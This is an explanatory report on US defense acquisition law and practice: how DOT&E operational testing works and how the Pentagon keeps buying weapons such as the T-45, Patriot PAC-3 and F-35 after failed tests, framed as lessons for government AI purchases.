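# How Defense Buyers Respond When Weapons Fail Safety and Operational Tests, and What This Implies for Government Purchases of AI

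## How the United States tests weapons and decides to buy them

The United States Department of Defense (DOD, or "the Pentagon"; since September 2025 the administration has also called it the Department of War) tests its major weapons under realistic combat conditions before buying them in large numbers. Ordinary troops operate the new system against a simulated enemy, military test agencies collect the data, and an office independent of the buyers reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Some systems have entered service despite doing badly in these tests. Government agencies that buy artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice whenever a useful product draws a safety warning, and weapons purchases offer decades of evidence on how a government buyer behaves in that position. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing who runs the tests, who decides whether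 to buy, and what legal effect a bad result has.

### Why Congress created a separate test office

In 1972, well before there was a test office, Congress began requiring DOD to provide operational test results on major weapons before committing to production. Problems continued, according to *Acquisition Reform* (1994), Louis Rodrigues's Senate testimony for GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general and others kept reporting that weapons entered production without adequate tests, that fielded systems did not meet their requirements, and that the operational tests themselves were poor.

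*Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* (Stimson Center, 2025) recounts that by 1982 Pentagon insiders were passing material to reporters, and articles about failed weapon tests appeared steadily in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The Congressional Military Reform Caucus, which drew dozens of members from both parties, was looking for a proposal that could pass. Senator David Pryor, one of its chairmen, offered an amendment to create a test office outside the acquisition bureaucracy, with a director who would report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress without prior review by the military services. Pentagon leaders and the defense industry objected. Pryor compared the existing arrangement to letting students set, supervise and mark their own exam, and said his amendment would end it. President Reagan signed the amendment into law on September 24, 1983.

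*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (POGO), a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, traces the law to rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York. POGO and the Stimson Center are both critics of Pentagon buying, but the GAO testimony supports the main point, that Congress did not trust what it was hearing about new weapons. The new post was the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, and both the person and the office are called DOT&E.

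### From first design to full-rate production

Suppose the Army wants a new type of armored troop vehicle and expects to buy 2,000. A program office, the military team that manages the development and purchase of one system, is responsible for cost and schedule. A program manager runs the office, but a more senior official, the milestone decision authority, approves the major steps. That official may be an Under Secretary of Defense or the Army's acquisition executive.

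Developers, users and testers first write a master plan that sets out the test events, the resources for them and the criteria for judging the vehicle. By law DOT&E oversees every major program, and it must approve the plan for any program it oversees, as GAO explained in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). The decision authority then approves development of the full system, a step called Milestone B, and also decides how many vehicles the factory may build in its first production runs.

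Developmental testing comes next. The manufacturer, government laboratories and DOD test organizations check the vehicle against its specifications and report faults to the designers while design changes are still cheap. Late in this phase, the Army's operational test agency may also try out early vehicles in an "operational assessment", which gives the decision authority a first indication of how the design will perform when soldiers use it.

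At Milestone C the decision authority approves the start of production. The factory begins with low-rate initial production, a first and supposedly small run, although in practice the Pentagon has sometimes bought a large share of a weapon at this stage. Some of the new vehicles go straight to the initial operational test. The Army's operational test agency, which reports to the Army's chief of staff and not to the program office, plans this test and runs it. Soldiers from an ordinary unit drive, fight and repair the vehicle under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Live fire testing is a separate matter: testers shoot at the vehicle with munitions it would probably meet in war and study the damage to it and the likely harm to its crew. (For a missile or a shell, they fire it at realistic targets to see how lethal it is.)

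DOT&E watches the operational test, analyzes the data independently of the Army and writes its report. *Production and Deployment (P&D) Phase*, from the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, says that DOT&E gives its opinion before the milestone decision authority decides on full-rate production, meaning production in quantity.

Program managers work to cost and schedule goals, and GAO found that they may see reducing or delaying tests as a reasonable way to make up for overruns. Still, military officials named only 42 of the 454 programs that DOT&E oversaw in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 as having had a significant dispute with the office. GAO examined ten of the disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all of them.

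A bad test result can delay a program. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes tests of a Navy system for sharing radar tracks, newly installed on a surveillance aircraft. The system produced many more duplicate tracks than the older version, and the Navy's acquisition executive postponed the full-rate production decision until engineers could find and fix the cause. The same report covers 115 programs that ran at least six months late. Testers had found performance problems in 87 of them, while problems conducting the tests contributed to delay in 26 and were never the only cause. This is good evidence against the complaint that testing itself holds programs up. The figures can't be used to estimate how often a bad result leads to a delay, because the analysts chose only programs that were late.

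### Effective, suitable and safe

In its report, DOT&E gives its opinion on whether the system is operationally effective and operationally suitable. A system is effective if typical users can accomplish its mission with it in the environment where they expect to fight. It is suitable if it is fit for troops to keep using in the field. The Pentagon's governing instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), lists safety as one of fifteen considerations under suitability, along with others such as reliability, maintainability, transportability and training.

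A safety failure therefore tends to reach the decision authority as a finding of "not suitable". If the troop vehicle's brakes catch fire on long descents, the headline finding will probably be "not suitable", with the fire described in the supporting pages. A vehicle that merely breaks down too often receives the same finding, so the number of "not suitable" findings is not a count of unsafe weapons. The instruction also sets no minimum for any single item; evaluators give each one "consideration". The definition therefore allows a system with a known hazard to be found suitable overall.

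Danger from enemy weapons falls under survivability, which live fire tests measure. A troop vehicle that burns when a rocket hits it has a survivability problem, whereas exhaust that poisons the crew is a suitability problem. Suitability and survivability are tested separately, under different statutes.

None of those statutes defines a failed safety test. This report counts a system as having failed a safety demonstration if it missed a safety threshold in its test plan, if DOT&E made an adverse finding on safety grounds, or if another official evaluation reported an unresolved hazard. The last criterion is the broadest because it includes cases where no one ran a pass-or-fail test but a service test agency or an auditor documented the hazard.

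### What the four statutes require

Four sections of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, govern this process. Section 139, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, creates the Director's office. The President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for removing a Director. The Director is independent of the officials responsible for acquisition, may give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and may see any DOD record the Director considers necessary. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it. The Director reports to the Secretary and Congress each year by January 31. Amendments of December 2025 require the Director to align operational testing with the objectives of the acquisition system. They also require the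 Secretary to request enough money for the office, whose staff the Pentagon had cut that year.

Section 139 also requires the Director to ensure that safety concerns from an operational test reach the program manager in good time "for consideration in the acquisition decisionmaking process." The section does not require the program manager, who is responsible for the program's cost and schedule, to do more than consider them.

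Section 4231 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs low-rate production. For most weapons, this means the minimum quantity needed to supply the operational test, establish a production base, and let the factory increase its production rate in an orderly way. The official who makes the Milestone B decision sets the quantity and must approve any increase. The quantity can exceed 10 percent of the planned total, but the Secretary must then give Congress the reasons. The Army could, for example, plan 500 of its 2,000 troop vehicles, or 25 percent, as low-rate production if the Secretary explained why. Ships and satellites follow a looser rule, the minimum quantity and rate that is feasible and preserves the production base, because their builders seldom reach a full production rate.

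Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs live fire testing. A major system with features to protect its users may not go beyond low-rate production until testers have loaded it with the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat and fired realistic munitions at it, and the Secretary of Defense has reported the results to Congress. The testing must focus mainly on potential casualties among the users. The Secretary may waive the test by certifying to Congress, normally before Milestone B, that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". Alternatively, the Secretary may allow testers to fire only at components and rely on modeling and analysis for the rest. In either case, the Secretary must explain how DOD will evaluate survivability without the full test. In time of war or mobilization, the President may suspend the whole section.

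The law requires live fire tests to take place early enough "to allow any design deficiency demonstrated by the testing to be corrected" before production goes beyond the low rate. Rodrigues, summarizing the law in 1994, described it as requiring that deficiencies be corrected, but the text requires only a schedule that leaves time to correct them.

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* follows the same pattern for operational testing. A major weapon program may not proceed beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test "is completed". Computer modeling, simulation or a study of the design documents does not count as the test, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only in the support roles they would have in combat. DOT&E must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. This is the office's strongest power over a program, because the test cannot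 begin without an approved plan and full-rate production is unlawful until the test is done. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The congressional defense committees must receive the report exactly as the Secretary received it, along with any comments the Secretary wishes to add. DOD may not make the final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report.

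So the law requires a completed test and a delivered report, but not a passing result. If DOT&E finds the troop vehicle neither effective nor suitable, the decision authority can still approve the remaining vehicles without violating any of these four statutes, once the report has reached the Secretary and the committees. Congress plainly hoped that systems would pass first, since section 4231 describes low-rate production as leading to full-rate production "upon the successful completion of operational testing." But that phrase helps determine how many units to build early and places no condition on the later decision.

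One argument for leaving the decision to officials' judgment is that a flawed new vehicle may still protect soldiers better than the one they have. Since 2017 the services have had express permission to send Congress a comparison with the older equipment. DOT&E wrote in 2014 that testers provide information, and acquisition executives weigh whether the problems are serious enough to justify a delay. Rodrigues argued instead for "fly before buy". If a program won its funding by promising to meet certain requirements, he said, DOD should strictly limit its commitment until the system has demonstrated that it meets them. The statutes partly follow this approach by holding back full-rate production until the test evidence is in. The decision authority then decides whether to proceed, and Congress can refuse the money.

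The report can even come after the decision. DOD sometimes sends a system to operational use, or makes procurement funds available for it, before the full-rate decision. In 2006 Congress added a paragraph to section 4171 requiring the Director, in those cases, to send the Secretary and the defense committees a report "as soon as practicable after the decision". A similar 2008 rule for live fire testing applies when DOD fields or funds a system before Milestone C. If the Army had rushed its first hundred troop vehicles to a war zone, soldiers could have been driving them before Congress received DOT&E's findings.

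## What usually follows a failed test

When a weapon does badly in an operational test, the Pentagon usually delays the next formal decision, pays for repairs and keeps buying the weapon, and it seldom cancels the program. Auditors and testers have documented this response in several surveys since the early 1990s. The way programs were selected for each survey could have biased its results, but the selection methods differed and the results were still similar.

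### How often systems fail

Bad results are common. According to DOT&E's *FY 2007 Annual Report* (2007), the office had sent Congress 144 reports on individual systems since 1983 and found 103 of the systems (72 percent) suitable. The share was lower in the latest year, when the office found seven of eight systems effective but only four suitable.

The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), written by a task force of the Pentagon's outside advisers, put the failure rate higher. About half of the programs that had completed their initial operational test since 2000 were not effective, not suitable, or both. Poor reliability was the main shortcoming. The task force blamed cuts in the acquisition and test workforce, along with the decline of "reliability growth", which means testing a system from the start of development and correcting each fault as it appears. The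 Navy had a better record than the Pentagon as a whole. In 264 test events between fiscal 1999 and May 2007, its systems proved effective 86 percent of the time and suitable 67 percent.

Reliability rates depend heavily on what the analyst counts. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study the Pentagon commissioned, includes two sets of figures that almost certainly measure different things. It reports that 30 percent of 170 systems under DOT&E's oversight since 1985 had not demonstrated the required reliability. It also gives Pentagon estimates for the largest programs, in which only 41 percent of operational tests met the reliability requirement between 1985 and 1990, and 20 percent between 1996 and 2000.

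Missing a reliability threshold does not automatically make a system unsuitable, because crews may be able to repair the failures easily or the threshold may have been too strict. DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report* covers 52 systems that the office reported on to Congress between 2006 and 2011. DOT&E found 36 of them suitable, although only 26 met their reliability threshold.

The most recent counts are in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In fiscal 2025 the office found 4 of 11 systems effective, 3 of 13 suitable and 6 of 12 survivable. Over the previous nine years, the shares were 53 percent for effectiveness, 48 percent for suitability and 30 percent for survivability. DOT&E's suitability findings over the whole period look like this:

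| Years | Systems judged | Found suitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 to 2007 | 144 | 103 | 72% |
| 2006 to 2011 | 52 | 36 | 69% |
| Fiscal 2016 to 2024 | 159 | 77 | 48% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 13 | 3 | 23% |

The last row calls for caution. If each of the thirteen systems had the earlier 48 percent chance of a good finding, three or fewer would still receive one about 6 percent of the time. The table also counts only full passes, so it excludes two systems that DOT&E rated "partially" suitable. If earlier directors passed borderline systems, part of the long decline reflects stricter grading.

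The mix of programs has changed too. GAO counted 90 programs that DOT&E dropped from oversight after an order by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some had been canceled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Outsiders will also find it harder to make such comparisons. POGO found that DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on July 30, 2026. DOD called this a security measure, although the files were still online in mid-August.

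We do not know how many of these failures concerned safety. DOT&E lists "safety issues" among the shortfalls of the ten systems that did not fully pass on suitability in fiscal 2025, along with unreliable hardware and software and poor training, but gives no number for each. Most of the evidence on what buyers do after a failed test is therefore about failed tests in general rather than safety failures in particular.

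### GAO's twenty examples

The broadest early survey of how buyers respond is GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1994). Senator Pryor, who sponsored the law that created DOT&E, and Senator William Roth had asked whether low-rate production was yielding weapons that performed adequately. The report draws on well over 100 earlier GAO reports and lists 20 systems in two tables. Twelve entered low-rate production before any operational test and, according to the table's title, later ran into problems in testing. The other eight showed faults in an early operational test and entered production with the faults uncorrected.

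GAO found that the military had deployed inadequate versions of 17 of the 20 systems. It considered it too early to say for the C-17 transport aircraft and a family of Army trucks, and not applicable for the Airborne Self-Protection Jammer, which the Pentagon terminated after it failed its tests. The only other terminated program in the tables is the Navy's F-14D fighter, which counts among the 17 because the Navy had acquired 55 aircraft before the program ended.

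In the remaining cases, the services mostly kept buying, and they often paid again for fixes. The Navy had bought and deployed over 700 radar warning receivers for $467 million by the time operational tests revealed serious problems. It then spent another $96 million to correct and upgrade them. In 1989, when about 2,000 of a planned 4,604 units of a different warning receiver were on contract, Army testers recommended curtailing production, but it continued. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the Palletized Load System, a family of heavy Army trucks, even though operational testing had shown it was not suitable and its design still needed changes.

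GAO used "deployed" loosely. The Air Force bought 72 electronic test sets for $272 million before testing them operationally, learned that they would not meet requirements, and put them in storage. GAO still marked them as deployed. It did the same for an improved jammer whose operational test had not started, so that system had not failed an operational test. The 17 are better described as systems that the military bought despite serious known problems, and not all of them were in the hands of troops.

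The larger weakness is that GAO chose the systems as "a few of the many examples" of buying too early. Because its auditors picked them for having gone wrong, the tables cannot show what share of all programs had such trouble. DOD objected partly on this ground. It accepted much of the information as factual but questioned the size of the problem and called some of the implications misleading. The selection is also lopsided. Twelve of the 20 systems are jammers, warning receivers or other electronic warfare equipment. Eleven were not "major" programs, so the statutory ban on full-rate production before an operational test did not cover them. GAO cites a safety finding for only one system, a training aircraft.

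### An unsafe trainer and an unready jammer

That aircraft was the T-45A Goshawk, a jet that Navy students use to learn to land on carriers. The Navy had committed to buying 20 percent of the planned fleet before the scheduled flight tests, according to GAO's *T-45 Training System* (1990). One year into low-rate production, operational testers found that the T-45A was not effective in a carrier environment and not suitable because of safety deficiencies.

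The Navy gave the T-45A a new engine, new wings and a modified rudder rather than cancelling the aircraft or accepting it as it was. But it wanted to keep ordering aircraft before the corrections were proven. In December 1990, more than two years into production, GAO told Defense Secretary Richard Cheney that the Navy had not yet demonstrated a stable design. GAO recommended that he withhold approval for further production commitments until the Navy had taken minimum steps to reduce the risk, including completing a phase of operational testing to verify the corrections. GAO reported in 1994 that low-rate production made up a third of the planned purchase.

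The T-45A turned out well. Defense Industry Daily's *US Carrier Pilots’ T-45 Training System* reports that the Navy came to train its pilots with 25 percent fewer flying hours and 42 percent fewer aircraft than before, and planned to fly the Goshawk until 2035. If the Navy had canceled the program after the first operational test, it would have lost a useful trainer. The case supports the Pentagon's view that a weapon can be repaired after it fails a test. It also supports GAO's view that the Navy should have made the repairs before ordering aircraft, since it might later have to modify any it ordered before the design settled.

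The Air Force started producing the ALQ-184, a radar jammer for tactical aircraft, before operational testing. The test results were poor, and DOT&E recommended stopping production, but the jammer was already in full-rate production, which continued. The recommendation had no legal force, and the ALQ-184 was not a major program.

GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1990) reports that every ALQ-184 jammer delivered to the squadrons needed substantial repairs, including new components, before it could be considered operational. The Air Force then temporarily grounded the jammers because of an unsolved performance defect and began a modification program. When GAO visited a fighter wing that had received 24 of them, it found most in storage. By then the Air Force had spent about $464 million on the ALQ-184 and expected to spend another $636 million. GAO suggested that Congress consider opposing the additional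 money because DOD planned further production without requiring the jammer to perform satisfactorily in an operational test.

### Repairs, delays and cancellations

The 52 systems in DOT&E's fiscal 2011 count are a fairer sample than GAO's because they include every system on which the office reported to Congress in those years, whatever the result. DOT&E did not find 16 of them suitable, and 26 missed their reliability threshold. The Pentagon cancelled none of the 52. The count excludes programs cancelled before operational testing, and officials had had little time to cancel the newest systems. Even so, the lack of cancellations among those 16 systems is strong evidence that the Pentagon does not feel obliged to cancel a system because it is unsuitable.

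Programs should fix known problems before the operational test, and some do. In fiscal 2014, four programs postponed their tests to fix them and then did well, but they were a small minority. *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for that year, covers 48 programs that went through an operational test. Testers found significant problems in 33 of them, and in 25 of those 33, at least one of the significant problems was known before the test began.

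DOT&E also checked what program offices had done about the known problems before an initial or follow-on test. Eight of eleven programs with suitability problems had put a fix in place, but five of nine with effectiveness problems had not identified a fix. These counts cover only programs in which a known problem appeared again, so even the installed fixes were presumably incomplete.

The Defense Science Board examined the reviews in which each service certifies that a system is ready for its test. It found that the certifying official was usually well aware of the risk of failure, yet major suitability problems had "rarely delayed" the start of the test. The board gave three reasons: tight funding, the low priority of long-term maintenance, and pressure to get new equipment to troops at war.

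Repairs put off in this way can come years later and cost a lot. The National Research Council gives the example of the F-22A fighter. After seven years of production, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to correct quality problems and help the aircraft meet its original reliability requirements.

Delay is the other usual result. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) gives details on the 115 late programs in that year's annual report. DOT&E selected them from the 320 programs on its oversight list in April 2014, leaving out any with a full-rate production decision in 2000 or earlier. The delays ranged from six months to 15 years. Testers had found performance problems in 87 of the programs: 38 only in developmental tests, 17 only in operational tests, and 32 in both. Most programs had more than one cause of delay, and funding, schedule or management problems affected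 72.

DOT&E's tables list 12 of the 115 programs, about one in ten, as cancelled after the delay. Eight were Army programs, including the Comanche helicopter, three were Navy programs, and one was an Air Force satellite program. In a thirteenth program, a package of brigade equipment, the Army cancelled three of the five systems. An earlier version of the study, in the fiscal 2011 report, found a similar rate, with six cancellations among 67 troubled programs, though the two samples probably overlap.

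One in ten is a rough figure. The sample covers only late programs, so it would miss any system that failed its test and went straight into full production, or that the Pentagon cancelled without first delaying it. Some of the 115 programs were still unfinished in 2014 and could have been cancelled later. But not all 12 cancellations followed from bad test results. Thirty-four of the 115 programs had also exceeded a statutory limit on cost growth, and cost alone can end a program.

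The Army's wider record suggests that cancellation is more common than these samples imply, but that test results are rarely the stated reason. A review for the Secretary of the Army found that the Army had terminated 22 major programs between 1990 and 2010. The reviewers blamed undisciplined requirements, weak analysis of alternatives and the loss of experienced staff. DOT&E pointed out that they did not mention testing, but it was responding to complaints that testing burdens programs, and the omission does not rule out that poor test performance contributed.

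Delay can also be milder than it sounds, because the delays in DOT&E's tables are often postponements of a formal decision while purchases continue. The Army kept buying Patriot PAC-3 missiles during a 15-year delay in the full-rate production decision. The decision on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting aircraft deliveries. The Pentagon postponed the production decision on the Navy's LPD 17 amphibious ships by nearly three years and eventually cancelled it, but the Navy still bought every ship in the class.

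## Buying before testing is finished

The Pentagon can postpone a full-rate production decision and keep buying the weapon because production has usually begun years earlier. Acquisition officials call it "concurrency" when a manufacturer produces a weapon while engineers are still developing and testing it.

Concurrency makes it gradually harder to stop a purchase because of a bad test result. After the first production order, the manufacturer sets up an assembly line, suppliers hire workers and make parts, and the services train crews and plan to retire older equipment. More orders usually follow each year. If the operational test then goes badly, the Pentagon has already paid for part of the purchase, and the units it has received need repairs. It can pay for the repairs, or lose most of what it has bought and start paying for something else.

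GAO found in a 1994 survey that the services rarely stopped or significantly slowed low-rate production once it had begun, even when approval for full-rate production was late. It concluded that the decision to start low-rate production was in many cases the real decision to buy in quantity. Yet Pentagon policy at the time did not make the start of low-rate production a required milestone, and for many major programs the services planned no operational testing before that point.

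### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a buyer plans to spend $10 billion on a new weapon. An adequate alternative costs $8 billion, but the buyer expects the new weapon to perform better and thinks the improvement is worth the extra $2 billion. The operational test then shows that the new weapon will only match the alternative, and only after $1 billion of repairs.

If the test result arrives before production, the purchase would cost $11 billion including repairs and the alternative would cost $8 billion, so the buyer should choose the alternative. Suppose instead that the same result arrives after the buyer has spent $5 billion. Finishing the purchase would then cost $6 billion (the remaining $5 billion plus $1 billion for repairs), while the alternative would still cost $8 billion, so the buyer should continue.

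| Spent before the result | Cost to finish and repair | Cost of the alternative | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $11 billion | $8 billion | Alternative |
| $2 billion | $9 billion | $8 billion | Alternative |
| $3 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | Equal |
| $5 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion | Continue |
| $8 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion | Continue |

Continuing becomes cheaper than switching once the buyer has spent more than $3 billion, which is 30 percent of the production cost. In general, the threshold is P + R − A, where P is the production cost, R the cost of repairs and A the cost of the alternative. Past that threshold, the buyer can still use the test to decide what to repair, but has no financial reason to switch.

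This buyer compares only future costs, $6 billion against $8 billion, and so avoids the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of treating money already spent as a reason to spend more. If the repairs cost $4 billion, finishing would cost $9 billion, and a buyer who continued so as not to "waste" the first $5 billion would be committing the fallacy. An outsider would see both buyers continue after a bad test, so continuing is by itself weak evidence that anyone reasoned badly at that stage.

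The buyer made the costly choice earlier, when it started production without waiting for the test. It ends up paying $11 billion for something no better than the $8 billion alternative. The loss could easily be larger, because repairing finished units tends to cost more than changing a design. If early production raised the repair bill from $1 billion to $2 billion, the buyer would still continue, because finishing would cost $7 billion and the alternative $8 billion. It would then pay $12 billion in all.

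### How large low-rate production can become

The Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile, or AMRAAM, is a radar-guided missile for fighter aircraft. The original plan was to build 810 during two years of low-rate production, but that phase lasted six years and the manufacturers built over 4,100. GAO noted in a 1997 report on production rates that the program office had raised low-rate production to 900 missiles a year before operational tests were complete. After the missile completed those tests in 1992, annual production reached that level only twice, and the plan for 1997 to 2007 averaged 338 a year.

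Congress had tried to prevent this. The legislators who settled the final text of the 1989 law on low-rate production wrote that they did not condone repeated approvals that added up to a significant share of the planned purchase, but they put no fixed limit in the law.

The Pentagon planned to order dozens of F-22 fighters before testing was finished. Under the 1994 plan, the Air Force would decide on low-rate production in June 1998 and finish the initial operational test in November 2001. By then it would have approved 80 of the planned 442 aircraft, or 18 percent. GAO's 1997 report describes plans for four low-rate orders of 4, 12, 24 and 36 aircraft before the end of the test, at an estimated cost of nearly $11 billion. The Air Force thus planned to increase production ninefold before it had the test results.

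A service sometimes buys a large share of its weapons in low-rate production for reasons other than haste. The Navy bought all 1,073 of its MK-50 torpedoes this way because it had drastically cut the total it wanted, and it never sought full-rate approval.

The Army's medium trucks are a clearer case of paying twice. The Army signed a multiyear contract for up to 10,843 trucks before any operational test. It suspended the test after two months because the trucks were unreliable, but production continued while the contractor modified the design. By the time the trucks passed, the contractor had built over 2,000, and most of them needed extensive remanufacturing.

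### Patriot PAC-3

The military can also use a weapon in war before the decision on full-rate production. The PAC-3 is an upgrade of the Army's Patriot air defense system, with a new missile for intercepting ballistic missiles. It missed some performance thresholds in its 2002 operational test, but the Army kept buying missiles during the long delay in the full-rate decision. During the invasion of Iraq the next spring, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on March 23, 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the pilot.

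These deaths happened because the batteries mistook friendly aircraft for incoming missiles. The missed thresholds do not by themselves show that testers had predicted this error, because a system can miss a performance threshold for many other reasons. Stopping purchases of the new missile would not have removed the danger, because the Army already had Patriot batteries in service, and identification depends on the radar, its software, the crew's procedures and the signals from the aircraft. The case does show that deferring the production decision did not keep the system out of combat.

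### The F-35

The F-35, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon program, is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. Production started in 2006, and the initial operational test ended 17 years later, in September 2023. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 annual report, the office submitted its test report in February 2024, and the Under Secretary responsible for acquisition approved full-rate production in March.

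By the time of the full-rate decision, the services already had hundreds of F-35s. DOT&E counts 812 deliveries to them by the end of September 2025. Of these, 158 had a new set of computers and displays called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). The services did not start accepting TR-3 jets until July 2024. Almost all of the other 654 must have arrived before the full-rate decision, because the production line had already switched to TR-3. Those 654 jets are about 26 percent of the 2,470 aircraft the Pentagon plans to buy.

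#### What the completed test found

The public knows the results only from a redacted version of the report, which POGO obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024), DOT&E found that the US fleet's reliability, maintainability and availability remained below what the services expected, that the gun did not shoot straight, and that concerns about defense against cyberattack were unresolved. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* adds that the full report was highly classified and that the House and Senate armed services committees had only brief access to it. Congress had therefore received the report before the decision, as the law requires, but members had little opportunity to use it.

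GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) defines full-rate production as the point when a program has demonstrated "an acceptable level of performance and reliability." The F-35 received approval for full-rate production a month after DOT&E had reported substandard reliability. In February 2024, testers had also ordered a stop to operational testing of the fighter's latest software because of critical deficiencies and poor stability. The approval came during a nearly year-long pause in accepting new jets, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

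The decision probably could not have gone the other way. The services were already replacing older fighters with the F-35, and a refusal would have left them with about 650 aircraft that still needed repairs, upgrades and spare parts. DOT&E's findings came much too late to help anyone decide whether to have an F-35 fleet, though they could help officials decide what to fix.

#### Known faults and the cost of fixing them

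Lockheed Martin has delivered every F-35 production lot with "major variances", meaning the company asked to deliver aircraft that did not fully meet the contract specifications. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) counts 830 different variances, of which 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Since the tenth lot, delivered in 2018, aircraft have averaged about 40 variances each.

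Program officials told GAO that the variances were largely due to the deliberate choice to develop and produce the aircraft at the same time. Durability tests, which simulate years of flying, revealed many of them. Tests and inspections showed that some parts cracked or corroded early, worked loose, or needed replacement before the required 8,000 flight hours.

A variance is a departure from the contract and is not necessarily a safety hazard. The program closes a variance once Lockheed has put the fix on the production line and started work on delivered aircraft, so some aircraft may still lack the repair. It also closes some variances by permanently accepting the departure in exchange for something else, such as a lower price.

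The total cost of these retrofits is hard to isolate. The estimated cost of acquiring the F-35 rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in December 2023, and GAO has named concurrency and inadequate knowledge as major causes of the program's cost growth. But the increase does not measure the cost of concurrency, because the figures are not adjusted for inflation and the later one includes upgrades that were not in the original plan. Individual contracts do not isolate the cost of retrofits either. Chomsky reports in *Lockheed Martin awarded $991 million contract to deliver F-35 modification packages* that the Pentagon has ordered 432 packages for up to $991 million, or about $2.3 million each, but such packages can contain new capabilities as well as repairs.

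#### The same problem with the next upgrade

The program did the same with TR-3. Lockheed kept building jets with the new hardware although its software did not work reliably, and the unfinished aircraft accumulated at the company's sites. Program officials decided that leaving potentially more than 100 of them parked there was too risky. In July 2024 they began accepting jets that could be used for training but not combat, and withheld part of the payment. By May 2025 they had accepted 174, presumably including aircraft for foreign customers.

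GAO concluded that the program had contributed to this predicament by planning for high production rates before TR-3 was ready. Once the jets were built, accepting them was defensible, as continuing is in the worked example. The decision to keep building jets is harder to defend, because the program had known about the TR-3 problems for years and GAO had been reporting on them since 2021.

To make the new jets stable enough to accept, the program had switched off some combat functions that older F-35s already had. At the end of September 2025, DOT&E reported that the US services had received no combat-capable TR-3 jets. No TR-3 jet had completed a dedicated operational test, and the program office had judged the newest software unsuitable for such a test.

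Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026), by contrast, describes the TR-3 software as complete and reports a record 191 jets delivered in 2025. The two accounts may be compatible, since a manufacturer can finish developing software before anyone has tested it in realistic combat conditions. DOT&E's account is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the aircraft is ready for combat.

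The software for the older jets was also late and deficient. The program planned three versions of the latest release and needed at least thirteen. It had planned to field the release in March 2023, but testers did not receive a version ready for dedicated operational testing until September 2025. During fiscal 2025, they filed 17 deficiency reports on the release, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier software.

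#### The fleet in 2026

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 and 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could perform all of their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent. Much of the decline came from problems with spare parts and slow repairs, which were not purely a result of buying jets before testing was finished. But Air Force officials attributed the decline in 2025 partly to new jets that the program had accepted without working software. The program office wants an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031 to improve readiness.

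In response to an earlier DOT&E report, the F-35 program office said that the testers had not adequately described its corrective actions, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*. The office had been fixing faults, but readiness kept falling.

Production is still running ahead of development. Lockheed has delivered six F-35s to the Marine Corps without any radar because a new radar is late, according to Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars*. The Pentagon still plans to buy about 1,700 more F-35s by the mid-2040s. In October 2026 it agreed with Lockheed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 (Scanlon 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*), which Congress must still approve and fund.

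The F-35 shows that a buyer can wait 17 years for test results and then have no practical way to act on the most important ones. It may still have been a good purchase. The Pentagon considers it vital to US combat operations, and a fighter with serious faults may be better than the older aircraft it replaces.

### The case for starting early

The main argument for concurrency is urgency. If an enemy is fielding better weapons, troops may be safer with an imperfect new system now than with a finished one several years later. Starting early can also save money. If the manufacturer had built a few test vehicles and then waited a year or two for the results, it might have had to lay off its workers, and some suppliers might have left the business. In its comments on GAO's 1997 report, the Pentagon argued that raising production during the test lets a contractor hire and train a production team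 and keep it working. The Pentagon had earlier opposed mandatory testing before production and fixed limits on early quantities because they could stretch out production or stop it.

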